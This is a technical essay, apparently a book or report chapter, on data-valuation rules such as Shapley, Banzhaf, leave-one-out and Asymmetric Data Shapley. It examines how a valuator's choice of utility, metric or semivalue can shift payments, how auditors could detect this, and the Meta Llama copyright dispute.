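Log-loss can disagree with accuracy because it depends on how confident the model is. For example, adding a record to the training data might raise the predicted probability of illness from 45% to 55% for an ill patient and from 60% to 90% for a healthy one. If the model flags everyone above 50%, its accuracy on these two patients rises from zero to 50%. But the average log-loss worsens from 0.86 to 1.45, because the model now gives the healthy patient a 90% chance of being ill. The record's marginal contribution is therefore positive under accuracy but negative under log-loss.

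### Problems with the reported correlations

The correlations in the table have standard errors of at most 0.04, so differences between random orders explain little of the disagreement. But the standard errors don't account for the choice of the 100 training points and 50 test cases. With 50 test cases, accuracy moves in steps of 2 percentage points, and if only five are positive, recall moves in steps of 20 points. A different sample could give quite different correlations, especially where positive cases are rare.

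The calibration used by Tamine and colleagues can't have worked as described. They set each model's cutoff so that it would flag a fraction of cases equal to the fraction of positives in the training data. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of test cases that are true positives. If every model had flagged the same fraction $\gamma$ of the test cases, accuracy would be a constant plus $2\lambda$ and F1 would be a constant times $\lambda$, so the two metrics would rank the training data identically. They ranked it differently, so the fraction of test cases flagged must have varied, perhaps because the cutoffs came from predictions on the training data. All of the disagreement between accuracy and F1 depends on this variation.

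The rule for stopping early may have affected the comparison with log-loss. As written, it stops adding records in a given random order once ten additions have left the score unchanged, even if the ten aren't consecutive. Accuracy on 50 cases often stays the same when one record is added, so the rule could take effect long before the model has settled. Log-loss changes slightly with almost every record and would seldom trigger the rule. If Tamine and colleagues applied the rule to each metric separately, the accuracy values would depend more on small coalitions than the log-loss values, and some of the disagreement between them would come from the sampling procedure.

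Some of the correlations are also inconsistent with one another. Three rankings either all put two datapoints in the same order, or one differs from the other two. A pair can be reversed in at most two of the three comparisons between rankings, so the percentages of reversed pairs can't add up to more than 200%. For Shapley on CREDIT, the correlations are −0.47 between accuracy and F1, −0.59 between accuracy and log-loss, and −0.43 between F1 and log-loss. These correspond to 73.5%, 79.5% and 71.5% of pairs being reversed, which add up to 224.5%.

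The Banzhaf figures for CPU are impossible for a similar reason. Accuracy and F1 disagree on only 7% of pairs, so their rates of disagreement with log-loss can differ by at most 7 percentage points. The reported correlations imply rates of 76.5% and 24%.

Tamine and colleagues also report how many of the top-ranked points two metrics share, and those numbers don't fit the correlations either. On BREAST, the Shapley rankings under accuracy and F1 share only 45% of their top 50 points, so changing the metric replaces 27 or 28 of them. Each point that leaves must swap order with each point that enters, which reverses more than 700 pairs, while a correlation of 0.95 allows only about 124.

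Many tied values, or a mixture of results from different runs, might explain some of these conflicts. Anyone relying on a single figure, including the −0.47 for CREDIT, should first rerun the public code. But the broader finding doesn't depend on the impossible figures. On TITANIC, the Shapley correlation between accuracy and F1 is −0.19, and the figures for that comparison pass both checks.

### Missing entries and noisy test cases

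Naggita and LaChance kept accuracy as the metric and compared 12 ways of repairing missing entries. On the contraceptive-choice data with 30% missingness, the Shapley rankings from two of these methods had a correlation of 0.32. Switching from one method to the other reversed the order of about 34% of pairs, and the changes weren't confined to the top or bottom of the ranking. But these two methods were picked as an illustration, and one of them, deleting the incomplete columns, is drastic when so much is missing.

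In a milder test, Naggita and LaChance used a software-defect dataset with only 1% missing data and tracked 15 complete records. The leave-one-out values of these records still varied with the method used to repair the missing data, sometimes enough to change their ranking drastically.

Leave-one-out values are especially prone to large changes in rank when the metric is accuracy. With 100 test cases, removing one record changes accuracy by a whole number of percentage points, and usually by zero. Many records then tie at zero, and a single test case can lift one record above all of them. A large change in rank may therefore reflect just one more case that the model gets right or wrong.

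Sampling error is less of a concern in Shen and colleagues' validation-noise experiments, because they calculate the Shapley values for their nearest-neighbour classifier with a formula instead of sampling random orders.

In tests with only two validation cases, adding noise reduced the number of training points with positive values by about 700 when both cases were away from the boundary between the two classes, and by about 500 and 300 for the other two combinations. Shen and colleagues also tested noise on six real datasets, on subjects from speech recognition to credit card defaults. They measured the spread and signs of the values, but not changes in rank. To find out whether a marketplace could use noise to control which contributors lose out, researchers would need to compare the values person by person.

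### One book in a large language model

These experiments mostly use tabular data and models that train quickly, because estimating the values can take millions of training runs. None of them involves valuing the training data of a large language model, so the results may not carry over to larger models. Bigger test sets would make accuracy change more smoothly, which should reduce some of the shifts. But the smallest coalitions would be even less like anything a developer would train on, so the choice of fallback rule would be harder to justify.

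The choice of measure can matter in a copyright dispute about a large model. Thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. An expert witness for Meta reportedly found that a single book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, and described the change as no different from noise. This measurement more closely resembles a leave-one-out value and wasn't a Shapley valuation.

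Meta had an obvious interest in a low number, but there's no evidence that its expert tried several measures and reported the lowest. The effect of one book may have been too small to detect. The result depends on treating each book separately, though. In the house-price example, the leave-one-out values of A and C are 5 and 32, which total 37. Removing both at once lowers the utility from 96 to 19, a loss of 77, because each partly makes up for the other's absence. Books can substitute for one another similarly, so the effect of removing thousands of them could be much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

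The choice of benchmark also affects the value a dataset receives. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes books as especially valuable training data. They are long, consistent and generally well written, which helps a model handle long prompts and remember earlier parts of a conversation. A benchmark of short questions would probably miss much of that benefit.

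Meta's staff thought books were valuable as a group. According to the order, one employee called them the best resources they could think of, and the head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. This is compatible with the 0.06% figure, because a company can value a large collection highly even if it would hardly miss any one item. An author negotiating alone would want to discuss the value of the whole collection, while Meta would prefer to discuss the value of that author's book.

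The plaintiffs' lawyers also played down the books' effect when it suited their argument. Meta had said it couldn't train language models without using copyrighted works on a large scale. In *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), the lawyers answered that Meta had already built models without the pirated collection, and that the infringement only made its models "marginally better relative to some of its competitors". They were comparing models trained with and without the whole collection, while Meta's expert was measuring the effect of one book.

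The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025. It held that the thirteen authors who sued weren't entitled to the market for licensing their books as AI training data, and that they had offered no evidence that text from Meta's models would dilute the market for the books themselves. The ruling on training applied only to those authors.

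## Valuation rules that leave less to the choice of utility

A market could limit what a dishonest valuator can do by adopting a valuation rule that depends less than the Shapley value on small coalitions or on the scale of the scores. Each of these rules blocks only some manipulations, and most either underpay useful data or reward useless data.

### Leave-one-out values

The leave-one-out value of one record in a set of 1,000 depends on only two models, one trained on all the records and one on the other 999. An analyst doesn't need a fallback rule for 999 records, so the choice of rule doesn't affect the value. In the house-price example, the values stay at 5 for A, 21 for B and 32 for C when the analyst treats single contributors as untrained.

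Increasing transformations of the score do not change the ranking either, because they keep the models in the same order. The most valuable item is still the one whose removal leaves the worst model. Under RMSE the values are 1, 3 and 4, so C still ranks first and A last.

The shares do change. A gets 8.6% under MSE and 12.5% under RMSE, a difference of about $39,000 from a $1 million pool. More extreme transformations can change the shares much more. If a client pays only for an MSE of at most 25, C is the only contributor whose removal alone makes the model fail, so C gets everything. If the limit is 4, removing any contributor makes the model fail, so each gets a third. C's Shapley share stays between a third and two thirds under any increasing transformation, so leave-one-out gives the valuator more room to change C's payment than the Shapley value does. Leave-one-out is better suited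 to data cleaning, which uses only the ranking, than to royalties.

Leave-one-out doesn't restrict whether the valuator uses accuracy or F1, how large the penalty for a false alarm is, or which test data is used. Diehl and Wilson also point out that it needs little compute, which helps both dishonest and honest valuators. Valuing 1,000 records takes only 1,001 trained models, so a dishonest valuator can quickly search for a favorable utility, and an honest one can check many utilities.

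The main drawback of leave-one-out is that it gives almost no value to data that has a substitute. Suppose the marketplace adds its own copy of C's data, and the second copy changes none of the trained models. Removing either copy then leaves the MSE unchanged, so both are worth zero, even though removing both would raise the MSE from 4 to 36. A and B keep their values of 5 and 21, and B's share rises from 36% to 81%. Under the Shapley value, each copy would still get 24.67. A valuator who favours B could therefore help B more by copying one file than by choosing any of the utilities considered so far.

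Leave-one-out values are also very sensitive to randomness in training. Wang and Jia trained neural networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed between five runs. For 20 of the images, the leave-one-out rankings from different runs had an average Spearman correlation of about 0.001. The correlation was 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. A valuator who trains models this way can get a new leave-one-out ranking from each seed and report the most convenient one.

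### Banzhaf values

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) explains that under the Banzhaf value, the size of the coalition an item joins follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from tossing a fair coin once for each of the other items.

With 1,000 records, an item therefore joins a coalition of about 500. The chance that the coalition has fewer than 100 records is below $10^{-150}$, compared with one in ten under Shapley, so a fallback rule for coalitions that small has practically no effect. This agrees with Diehl and Wilson's finding that fallback rules barely changed Banzhaf ranks.

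The protection weakens when there are few contributors. With 22 health centres, Banzhaf gives coalitions of fewer than five 0.4% of the weight, while Shapley gives them 23%. With three contributors, the protection disappears. Treating single contributors as untrained raises B's Banzhaf value from 27 to 44 and A's from 27.5 to 36, which moves B ahead of A.

Banzhaf also doesn't prevent score transformations from changing the ranking. Under RMSE, A's value is 2 and B's is 2.5, so B overtakes A just as it does under Shapley. With three contributors, the two rules always give the same gap between any two of them, because both put a weight of one half on comparing the two alone and one half on comparing them when each is joined with the third.

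Banzhaf values also don't add up to the utility of the full dataset, which is awkward when there is a fixed sum to divide. When Wang and Jia tested how well the two methods find wrong labels on 13 datasets, Banzhaf had a higher F1 score than Shapley on eight, a lower one on four and the same on one. On a fraud dataset, Banzhaf scored 0.47 and Shapley 0.65.

Banzhaf values are easier to estimate, though. Wang and Jia toss a coin for each item to decide whether it joins a coalition, and they use every trained model to estimate every item's value. The number of models needed for a given accuracy therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. This also means a dishonest valuator needs less computation to search for a favorable utility function.

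### What the safety margin covers

Wang and Jia recommend the Banzhaf value because of a theorem about how much the utilities can change before two items swap places in the ranking. They mainly consider random training noise but also mention adversarial attacks, so the theorem might seem to protect against a dishonest valuator.

It starts from how clearly one item beats another. For items $i$ and $j$, let

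$$\Delta_k(U) = \binom{n-2}{k-1}^{-1} \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i,j\} \\ |S| = k-1}} \big[U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S \cup \{j\})\big].$$

This is $i$'s average lead over $j$ when each joins the same $k-1$ other items. The utility $\tau$-distinguishes the pair if $\Delta_k(U) \ge \tau$ for every $k$ from 1 to $n-1$, where $\tau$ is a positive number. The safety margin is the smallest change that can make such a pair tie or swap:

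$$\text{Safe}(\tau) = \min_{i \ne j}\;\; \min_{U:\, \Delta_k(U) \ge \tau \text{ for all } k}\;\; \min_{\hat U:\, \psi_i(\hat U) \le \psi_j(\hat U)} \|\hat U - U\|.$$

The distance $\|\hat U - U\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in utility across all $2^n$ coalitions. Wang and Jia give a margin of $\tau$ for leave-one-out and $\tau\,2^{n/2-1}$ for Banzhaf, which is the largest of any semivalue. With 20 items, the margin is about $13\tau$ for Shapley and $512\tau$ for Banzhaf.

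These constants are all too large by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. For two items that score 1 and 0 on their own, $\tau$ is 1 and the stated margin is 1 under every semivalue. But changing both scores to 0.5 makes the items tie, and this moves the utility a distance of only 0.71. The correct constant for Banzhaf is $\tau\,2^{(n-3)/2}$. The correction doesn't change the comparison between the rules.

Banzhaf does withstand random noise better than leave-one-out or Shapley. Suppose the valuator evaluates every coalition that can be formed from 20 items, and each coalition's utility has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error in the gap between two items' values then has a standard deviation of $1.41\sigma$ under leave-one-out, $0.11\sigma$ under Shapley and $0.003\sigma$ under Banzhaf. Banzhaf's error is so small because it averages 262,144 comparisons, whose errors mostly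 cancel.

A new metric can change the utilities systematically, so the changes don't cancel. If every coalition's utility changes by $c$, the distance is $c\,2^{n/2}$, which grows with $n$ as fast as the Banzhaf margin. Even with the stated constant, the theorem guarantees the order only if $c < \tau/2$.

This limit is exact and applies to every semivalue. In each comparison, the change can lower $i$'s score by at most $c$ and raise $j$'s by at most $c$, so each $\Delta_k$ falls by at most $2c$. The gap $\psi_i - \psi_j$ is a weighted average of the $\Delta_k$, so it stays positive if they all do. If every $\Delta_k$ equals $\tau$, a change of $\tau/2$ in the worst direction produces a tie. This holds whatever the weights, so Banzhaf's worst-case tolerance for systematic change is no greater than that of Shapley or leave-one-out. Something else must explain why its rankings were steadier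 when Tamine and colleagues switched from accuracy to F1.

The house-price example shows how little the guarantee covers. C leads A by 15 when each is alone and by 27 when each joins B, so $\tau$ is 15 and their order is guaranteed if utilities change by less than 7.5. Switching to RMSE, rescaled so that the full dataset still scores 96, lowers the utility of A and B together from 64 to 48. That change of 16 exceeds the limit, although C still ranks above A because it is ahead in both comparisons. A leads B by 17 when each is alone but trails by 16 when each joins C. No positive $\tau$ fits that pair, so the theorem does not cover the only ranking that the analyst can reverse.

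### Values that follow the production pipeline

Some coalitions are hard to score because they make no sense, not because they are small. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, give the example of a label audit, a service that finds and corrects wrong labels. Suppose the data alone improves a model's accuracy by 20 points and the audit adds another 6. The Shapley value also requires the utility $x$ of an audit with no data to check. It gives

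$$\phi_{\text{data}} = 20 + \frac{6-x}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{audit}} = \frac{6+x}{2}.$$

If $x$ is 0, the data gets 23 and the audit gets 3. If $x$ is 6, the data gets 20 and the audit gets 6. Nothing in the pipeline determines $x$, so an operator that also sold audits could choose a high value for $x$.

Zheng and colleagues' alternative, Asymmetric Data Shapley, never uses $x$. The marketplace sorts the contributions into ordered groups, using documents such as processing logs and records of where data came from. It then calculates Shapley values within each group, with everything from the earlier groups already in place. If $P$ contains all the earlier contributions, the utility of a coalition $S$ within the group is

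$$U_P(S) = U(P \cup S) - U(P).$$

The data comes first and gets 20, and the audit comes second and gets 6. Zheng and colleagues call the general property completion invariance. Two utility functions that agree on every coalition the documented pipeline supports give the same values, whatever they assign to other coalitions.

Asymmetric Data Shapley also prevents copies from diluting payments. In simulated markets for handwritten-digit data, Zheng and colleagues combined two suppliers, a service that removed duplicate images, and a redundant copy of the cleaned data. The ordinary Shapley value gave the copy about 0.14 of the total 0.38 improvement in balanced accuracy and the service almost nothing, whereas Asymmetric Data Shapley gave the copy zero.

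Completion invariance doesn't help with contributions in the same group, because the method still needs the utility of every subset of that group. If 1,000 patients supply records independently, they form a single group, so the method reduces to the ordinary Shapley value and still needs a fallback rule. Completion invariance also doesn't prevent a transformation of the score from changing the ranking. If the house-price data arrived in the order C, B, A, then C would get 51, B 40 and A 5 under MSE, but C would get 3, B 4 and A 1 under RMSE, which puts B ahead of C.

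The method also makes the order itself worth manipulating. Suppose groups $G$ and $H$ are next to each other, after the earlier contributions $P$. Zheng and colleagues show that swapping them moves the absolute value of

$$I = U(P \cup G) + U(P \cup H) - U(P) - U(P \cup G \cup H)$$

from one group to the other. If C comes first in the house-price example, $I$ for A and B is 75 + 91 − 51 − 96 = 19. A gets 24 if it comes before B and 5 if it comes after, a difference of about $198,000 from a $1 million pool. Across all six orders, A's share ranges from 5.2% to 46.9%, whereas the four utilities in the earlier search changed its Shapley share by only 3.3 percentage points.

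The order matters most for exact copies, since the copy that comes first gets the full value and the other gets nothing. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) presents the method as a way to protect data creators from a packager who replicates their work. But a packager who successfully backdated the copy would take the creators' entire payment.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself prevent people from manipulating timestamps, records of origin or the division of a pipeline into units. They recommend fixing the order before anyone sees the resulting values. When the evidence leaves the order uncertain, they calculate a range instead. If the probability that A came before B is $\mu$, A's expected value is $5 + 19\mu$. If $\mu$ is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.7, A's expected value lies between 12.6 and 18.3. The range shows the uncertainty,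 but someone still has to judge which orders and probabilities are plausible.

### Valuation without a validation set

Another approach is to drop the test data. *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation* observes that data providers may struggle to agree on a validation set, and proposes to measure the diversity of the data instead. Let $X_S$ be a table with a row for each record in coalition $S$ and a column for each input variable. The coalition's utility is its volume,

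$$U(S) = \sqrt{\det(X_S^\top X_S)}.$$

Valuing data by volume requires no model, performance metric or test set. It also needs no fallback rule, because the volume is zero when there are fewer records than variables. Changing a variable's units multiplies every volume by the same number, so the shares don't change. The valuator can still choose which variables to include and whether to transform them, for example by replacing income with its logarithm.

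The drawback is that volume has little to do with data quality. *OpenDataVal* (2023) notes that the formula doesn't use labels, so a hospital could shuffle its diagnoses at random without losing any value. Copying records also raises the volume: with $f$ variables, submitting every record $k$ times multiplies it by $k^{f/2}$, so submitting everything twice doubles it when there are two variables. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the factor as $\sqrt k$, which is right only for a single variable.

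A modified version divides the space of possible records into small cubes to limit the reward for copying. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) says volume-based valuation is theoretically guaranteed to be robust to replication, but that guarantee can't apply to the plain formula. The documentation for OpenDataVal's *RobustVolumeShapley* describes the modification as a trade-off between resisting copies and measuring diversity finely. The cubes are 0.05 wide by default, and a valuator can change the width. Wider cubes can catch more slightly altered copies, but they may also treat different patients as copies.

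Information gain, another measure that needs no validation set, is how much the data reduces uncertainty about a model's parameters. For a model with Gaussian noise it is

$$U(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\!\left(I + K_S/\sigma^2\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $K_S$ records how similar the data points are to one another and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed variance of the noise. It ignores the observed outcomes too, and the formula treats copies as new evidence. Suppose a model has one unknown number with a prior variance of 1. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, one measurement is worth 0.35 and three copies of it are worth 0.69, twice as much. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.01, the copies are worth only 24% more than the original. The valuator's assumption about noise therefore determines how well copying pays.

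For a linear model with plenty of data, information gain is roughly the logarithm of the volume plus a constant. Choosing between the two measures is therefore another choice of how to rescale a score, and it can change both shares and ranks.

Other methods remove only some of the choices. *LAVA* (2023) compares the distribution of the training data with that of a validation set, so duplicating the whole training dataset doesn't change the result. It needs no learning algorithm, but the valuator still picks the validation set. *Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set* uses cross-validation error, measured by testing models on held-out parts of the training data. This removes the need for a separate validation set, but the valuator must still choose a learning algorithm and a measure of error.

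Sim and colleagues go further by asking the contributors to agree on a Bayesian model in advance. Such a model starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its parameters chosen before any data is used, so it can make predictions for every coalition, including the empty one, without a fallback rule. The utility is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the validation data, relative to its value under the prior alone. If there is no separate validation set, part of each contributor's data serves as one for the other contributors.

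A contributor's reward excludes the score on its own validation data, since it could otherwise tailor its training data to predict that validation data well. In experiments with three contributors, the first earned its highest reward when it was honest. But when it injected mislabelled synthetic data, the other two contributors' rewards also fell, because its data was used in scoring theirs. Sim and colleagues also assume a trusted mediator, and the guarantee of honesty depends on everyone accepting the model and the prior. A dishonest marketplace that could choose the model and the prior by itself would still control the utility.

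### Prices set in advance

Naggita and LaChance suggest that it may be easier to pay people fairly and consistently if a market sets prices beforehand, without using a learning algorithm or performance metric. A buyer could offer a fixed amount for each record or a flat fee for each hospital's archive. The choice of utility then can't affect anyone's payment. Contributors also know the price before they hand over their data, whereas under a valuation scheme they have to submit the data first.

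The drawback of a fixed price is that the buyer pays for data whether or not it helps. The Nottingham health centre, whose patients made the colon cancer model worse on average, would receive the same rate as every other centre. With a price per record, anyone who submitted the same patient's record twice would also be paid twice, unless the buyer checked for duplicates.

A biased operator can still design the price list in its own favor. Suppose A has 200 house-price records, B has 500 and C has 300, and the budget is $1 million. Paying per record would give B $500,000, while paying equal fees would give B about $333,000, so an operator who owned B would propose paying per record. But A and C could see what they would get and refuse to join. They can't do that if they learn the payment rule only after the model is finished.

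### Choosing the semivalue to suit the favoured group

A valuator who can choose the utility can often choose the semivalue too. The table gives the shares of A, B and C for every combination of utility and semivalue in the house-price example.

| Utility | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 26.2%, 25.7%, 48.1% | 26.7%, 26.2%, 47.1% | 8.6%, 36.2%, 55.2% |
| RMSE | 22.9%, 29.2%, 47.9% | 23.5%, 29.4%, 47.1% | 12.5%, 37.5%, 50.0% |
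| MSE with fallback | 25.9%, 34.2%, 39.9% | 27.8%, 34.0%, 38.2% | 8.6%, 36.2%, 55.2% |
| RMSE with fallback | 22.9%, 35.4%, 41.7% | 25.0%, 35.0%, 40.0% | 12.5%, 37.5%, 50.0% |

The gap between A's best and worst shares grows from 3.3 percentage points under Shapley alone to 19.2 across the whole table. B's grows from 9.7 to 11.8 and C's from 8.2 to 16.9. Switching from Shapley to leave-one-out under plain MSE gives B 36.2%, more than the search over utilities could find. The analyst could defend the switch as a precaution, since leave-one-out ignores small coalitions and keeps its ranking under any increasing transformation of the score. However, such transformations can still change the payments.

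Trying another semivalue takes little work. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that its method for valuing language-model fine-tuning data can switch semivalues without additional training runs. It also warns that switching changes what the values mean, because the efficiency axiom no longer holds. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) notes that methods that avoid retraining or validation data generally define different valuation rules instead of approximating the Shapley value. A valuator could try those rules as well.

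There are also continuous families of semivalues to search. Li and Yu describe the weighted Banzhaf values, which replace the fair coin with one that lands heads with probability $a$. The ordinary Banzhaf value has $a = 0.5$, and leave-one-out has $a = 1$. Under MSE, the gap between A and B is

$$\psi_A - \psi_B = 17(1-a) - 16a = 17 - 33a.$$

A is ahead of B when $a$ is below about 0.515 and behind when it is above, so a valuator could reverse their order by changing $a$ from 0.50 to 0.52. Wang and Jia's theorem shows that 0.5 is the best choice against arbitrary noise, so A could reasonably ask why the valuator used 0.52. A would have a weaker case against a switch from Shapley to leave-one-out, because both are standard rules with published arguments in their favour.

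## Auditing a valuation for sensitivity to the utility

A dishonest valuator searches for the utility that best suits its aims and reports only that one. An auditor can run the same search and report the best and worst results for each group. Diehl and Wilson suggest that the search could serve as a diagnostic tool. If the auditor publishes both results beside the official value, contributors can see how much of their payment depended on the valuator's choice of utility.

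### Reporting the best and worst results

Suppose the house-price analyst publishes the shares under RMSE with the fallback rule. An auditor who tries all four utilities would report these ranges:

| Contributor | Published share | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22.9% | 22.9% | 26.2% |
| B | 35.4% | 25.7% | 35.4% |
| C | 41.7% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

From a $1 million pool, B receives $354,000, of which about $97,000 depends on the choice of utility. The three contributors' highest shares add up to 109.7%, so no single utility could give all three their highest share, and a contributor's highest share isn't what they were owed.

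To check a utility that uses a different learning algorithm, the auditor needs the data and the code, and has to retrain the models. If only the metric or the cutoff for small coalitions changes, the auditor can work from a list of the sampled coalitions, their models' stored predictions and the test labels. Contributors' raw records can then stay private, but the auditor has to trust the predictions or test them by retraining a random sample of coalitions. If the stored predictions were false for 3% of coalitions, retraining 100 would expose at least one false set about 95% of the time.

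The auditor also needs a candidate set that the contributors have agreed on, because the range depends on which utilities are in it. Adding a contract that pays only for an MSE of at most 64 would lower the bottom of B's range from 25.7% to zero. An auditor could make any valuation look arbitrary by adding strange utilities, or make it look solid by including only utilities similar to the published one.

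Sampling error makes ranges look wider than they are. One remedy is to pick the best and worst utilities using half of the random orders, then measure the gap between them using the other half.

Few researchers run checks like this. Diehl and Wilson think this is because even one valuation takes so much computation. They praise a 2021 valuation of chest X-rays by Tang and colleagues, who repeated their calculations with other model architectures and test sets.

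### What a high share shows about intent

B's published share is the highest of the four, as one would expect if the analyst had searched on B's behalf. If an honest analyst would have been equally likely to choose any of the four utilities, this result is four times as likely from an analyst who favours B as from an honest one. Someone who had put the chance of favouritism at 10% should then raise it to about 31%. This is weak evidence of cheating, but it justifies asking the analyst for reasons.

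It is weaker still if the auditor picks B only after seeing the results, since each of the four utilities is the best for some group. Before seeing the results, the auditor should therefore name the groups to check, starting with data that the valuator owns or has a stake in.

A share below the top of its range also doesn't prove that the valuator chose the utility fairly. A valuator who expected an audit could choose MSE with the fallback rule, which gives B 34.2%. That is 1.2 points below B's maximum but 8.5 points above its share under plain MSE.

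### Datapoints as points in a plane

A range for every group is a lot to report when there are thousands of datapoints. Tamine and colleagues developed a way to summarise how sensitive the whole ranking is. It applies to any family of utilities formed by mixing two base utilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$:

$$u_\alpha = \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2.$$

Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the values of datapoint $i$ under $u_1$ and $u_2$. By linearity, its value under the mixture $\alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2$ is $\alpha_1 x_i + \alpha_2 y_i$. We can therefore plot each datapoint at $(x_i, y_i)$ and draw each utility as an arrow from the origin in the direction $(\alpha_1, \alpha_2)$. Projecting the points onto the arrow gives their ranking under that utility. The arrow's length doesn't affect the ranking, because doubling it doubles every value. Tamine and colleagues call the set of plotted points the dataset's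 spatial signature.

The three records from the earlier cost-ratio example, here called X, Y and Z, illustrate this. With the true positive rate and the false positive rate as base utilities, X is at $(10, 0)$, Y at $(4, -5)$ and Z at $(21, 10)$. Net benefit is the direction $(1, -t)$, where $t = p/(1-p)$. It points 45° below the horizontal axis at $p = 0.5$ and 56.3° below at $p = 0.6$.

Two datapoints tie when the arrow is perpendicular to the line joining them. If the arrow has angle $\theta$, so that $\alpha = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, then points $i$ and $j$ tie when

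$$(x_i - x_j)\cos\theta + (y_i - y_j)\sin\theta = 0, \quad \text{or} \quad \tan\theta = -\frac{x_i - x_j}{y_i - y_j}.$$

This gives two angles 180° apart. The pair swaps places in the ranking whenever the arrow passes either angle, and the ranking stays the same between swap angles.

| Pair | Difference between the points | Swap angle | Cost ratio $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Z | (11, 10) | −47.7° | 0.524 |
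| Y and Z | (17, 15) | −48.6° | 0.531 |
| X and Y | (6, 5) | −50.2° | 0.545 |

### The robustness score

For a utility at angle $\theta$, let $\rho_p(\theta)$ be the smallest turn, in either direction, that takes the arrow past $p$ swap angles. (This $p$ is a number of swaps and has nothing to do with the cost ratio.) The robustness score is the average turn over all starting directions, divided by 45°:

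$$R_p = \frac{1}{\pi/4}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\rho_p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The divisor comes from the case where all the points lie on one line, so every pair swaps at the same angle and its opposite. A random direction is between 0° and 90° from the nearer of the two, and 45° on average, which gives a score of 1. Tamine and colleagues treat this as the maximum. A score near zero means that a tiny turn would swap many pairs.

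The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate every datapoint's value under both base utilities, using the same random orders and trained models.
2. Calculate the swap angle of each pair, and its opposite.
3. Sort the angles.
4. For each gap between neighbouring angles, find the $p$-th swap angle in both directions and average the shorter turn over the gap.

With $n$ datapoints there are $n(n-1)$ angles, so sorting them takes $O(n^2 \log n)$ time. For 1,000 datapoints there are about a million angles, and sorting them is trivial compared with training the models.

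A hundred datapoints form 4,950 pairs, so without ties, 500 swaps lower the Kendall correlation with the original ranking by about 0.20. Tamine and colleagues calculated $R_{500}$ for their eight classification datasets. Their base utilities were $\lambda$, the fraction of test cases that are true positives, and $\gamma$, the fraction that the model classifies as positive.

| Dataset | Shapley $R_{500}$ | Average turn | Banzhaf $R_{500}$ | Average turn |
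|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREAST | 0.22 | 9.9° | 0.34 | 15.3° |
| TITANIC | 0.058 | 2.6° | 0.44 | 19.8° |
| CREDIT | 0.084 | 3.8° | 0.82 | 36.9° |
| HEART | 0.16 | 7.2° | 0.53 | 23.9° |
| WIND | 0.23 | 10.4° | 0.58 | 26.1° |
| CPU | 0.11 | 5.0° | 0.38 | 17.1° |
| 2DPLANES | 0.090 | 4.1° | 0.19 | 8.6° |
| POL | 0.090 | 4.1° | 0.19 | 8.6° |

Banzhaf has the higher score on every dataset. On TITANIC, for example, the utility has to turn nearly eight times as far under Banzhaf as under Shapley before 500 pairs swap order.

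Five hundred swaps is a coarse standard for data cleaning. If each of the lowest 10 of 100 datapoints swapped order with each of the next 10, a filter that deletes the lowest 10 would delete a completely different set, and this takes only 100 swaps. Larger selections are more stable. Replacing $L$ of the top 50 datapoints takes at least $L^2$ swaps, so 500 swaps can replace at most 22 of them.

### Why Banzhaf scores higher

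Tamine and colleagues plotted the datapoints and found that, under the Banzhaf value, the points lie almost on a straight line through the origin. Most pairs of points therefore swap ranks at nearly the same angle, so the ranking is stable in most other directions.

Points lie near a sloping line when their two coordinates are strongly correlated, and this depends on the semivalue's weights. Let $\omega_j$ be the total weight on joining coalitions of $j-1$ items. At that size, let $c_j$ be the covariance, across datapoints, between the average marginal contributions to $\lambda$ and to $\gamma$, and let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be their variances. If a datapoint's contribution to $\lambda$ at one size is uncorrelated with its contribution to $\gamma$ at any other size, the correlation between the two coordinates is

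$$\frac{\sum_j \omega_j^2\, c_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j \omega_j^2\, a_j}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \omega_j^2\, b_j}}.$$

On BREAST, the contributions to $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ align well at every coalition size, so the choice of semivalue has little effect on this correlation. On TITANIC, they align best at intermediate sizes, where Banzhaf puts most of its weight.

Tamine and colleagues conclude that the correlation rises as a semivalue concentrates on sizes where $c_j$ is large, but they ignore the variances. Suppose the contributions to coalitions of 10 have variances of 1 and a covariance of 1, while those to coalitions of 50 have variances of 4 and a covariance of 2. A semivalue that used only coalitions of 50 would have a larger covariance than one that used only coalitions of 10, but its correlation would be 0.5 instead of 1.

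Noise may also exaggerate the alignment. Tamine and colleagues checked their assumption on BREAST and TITANIC and found that, for each size, the covariances with all other sizes added up to at most 12% of the covariance at the same size. This is surprisingly low, because adding a record to 40 others should have nearly the same effect as adding it to 41, so contributions at neighbouring sizes should be closely related. Sampling noise would explain the result, because the estimates for different sizes come from different coalitions, while the $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ estimates for one size come from the same trained models. An auditor could test this by estimating the two coordinates from separate sets of random orders and attributing any alignment that disappears to noise.

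### A high score can hide the swaps that matter

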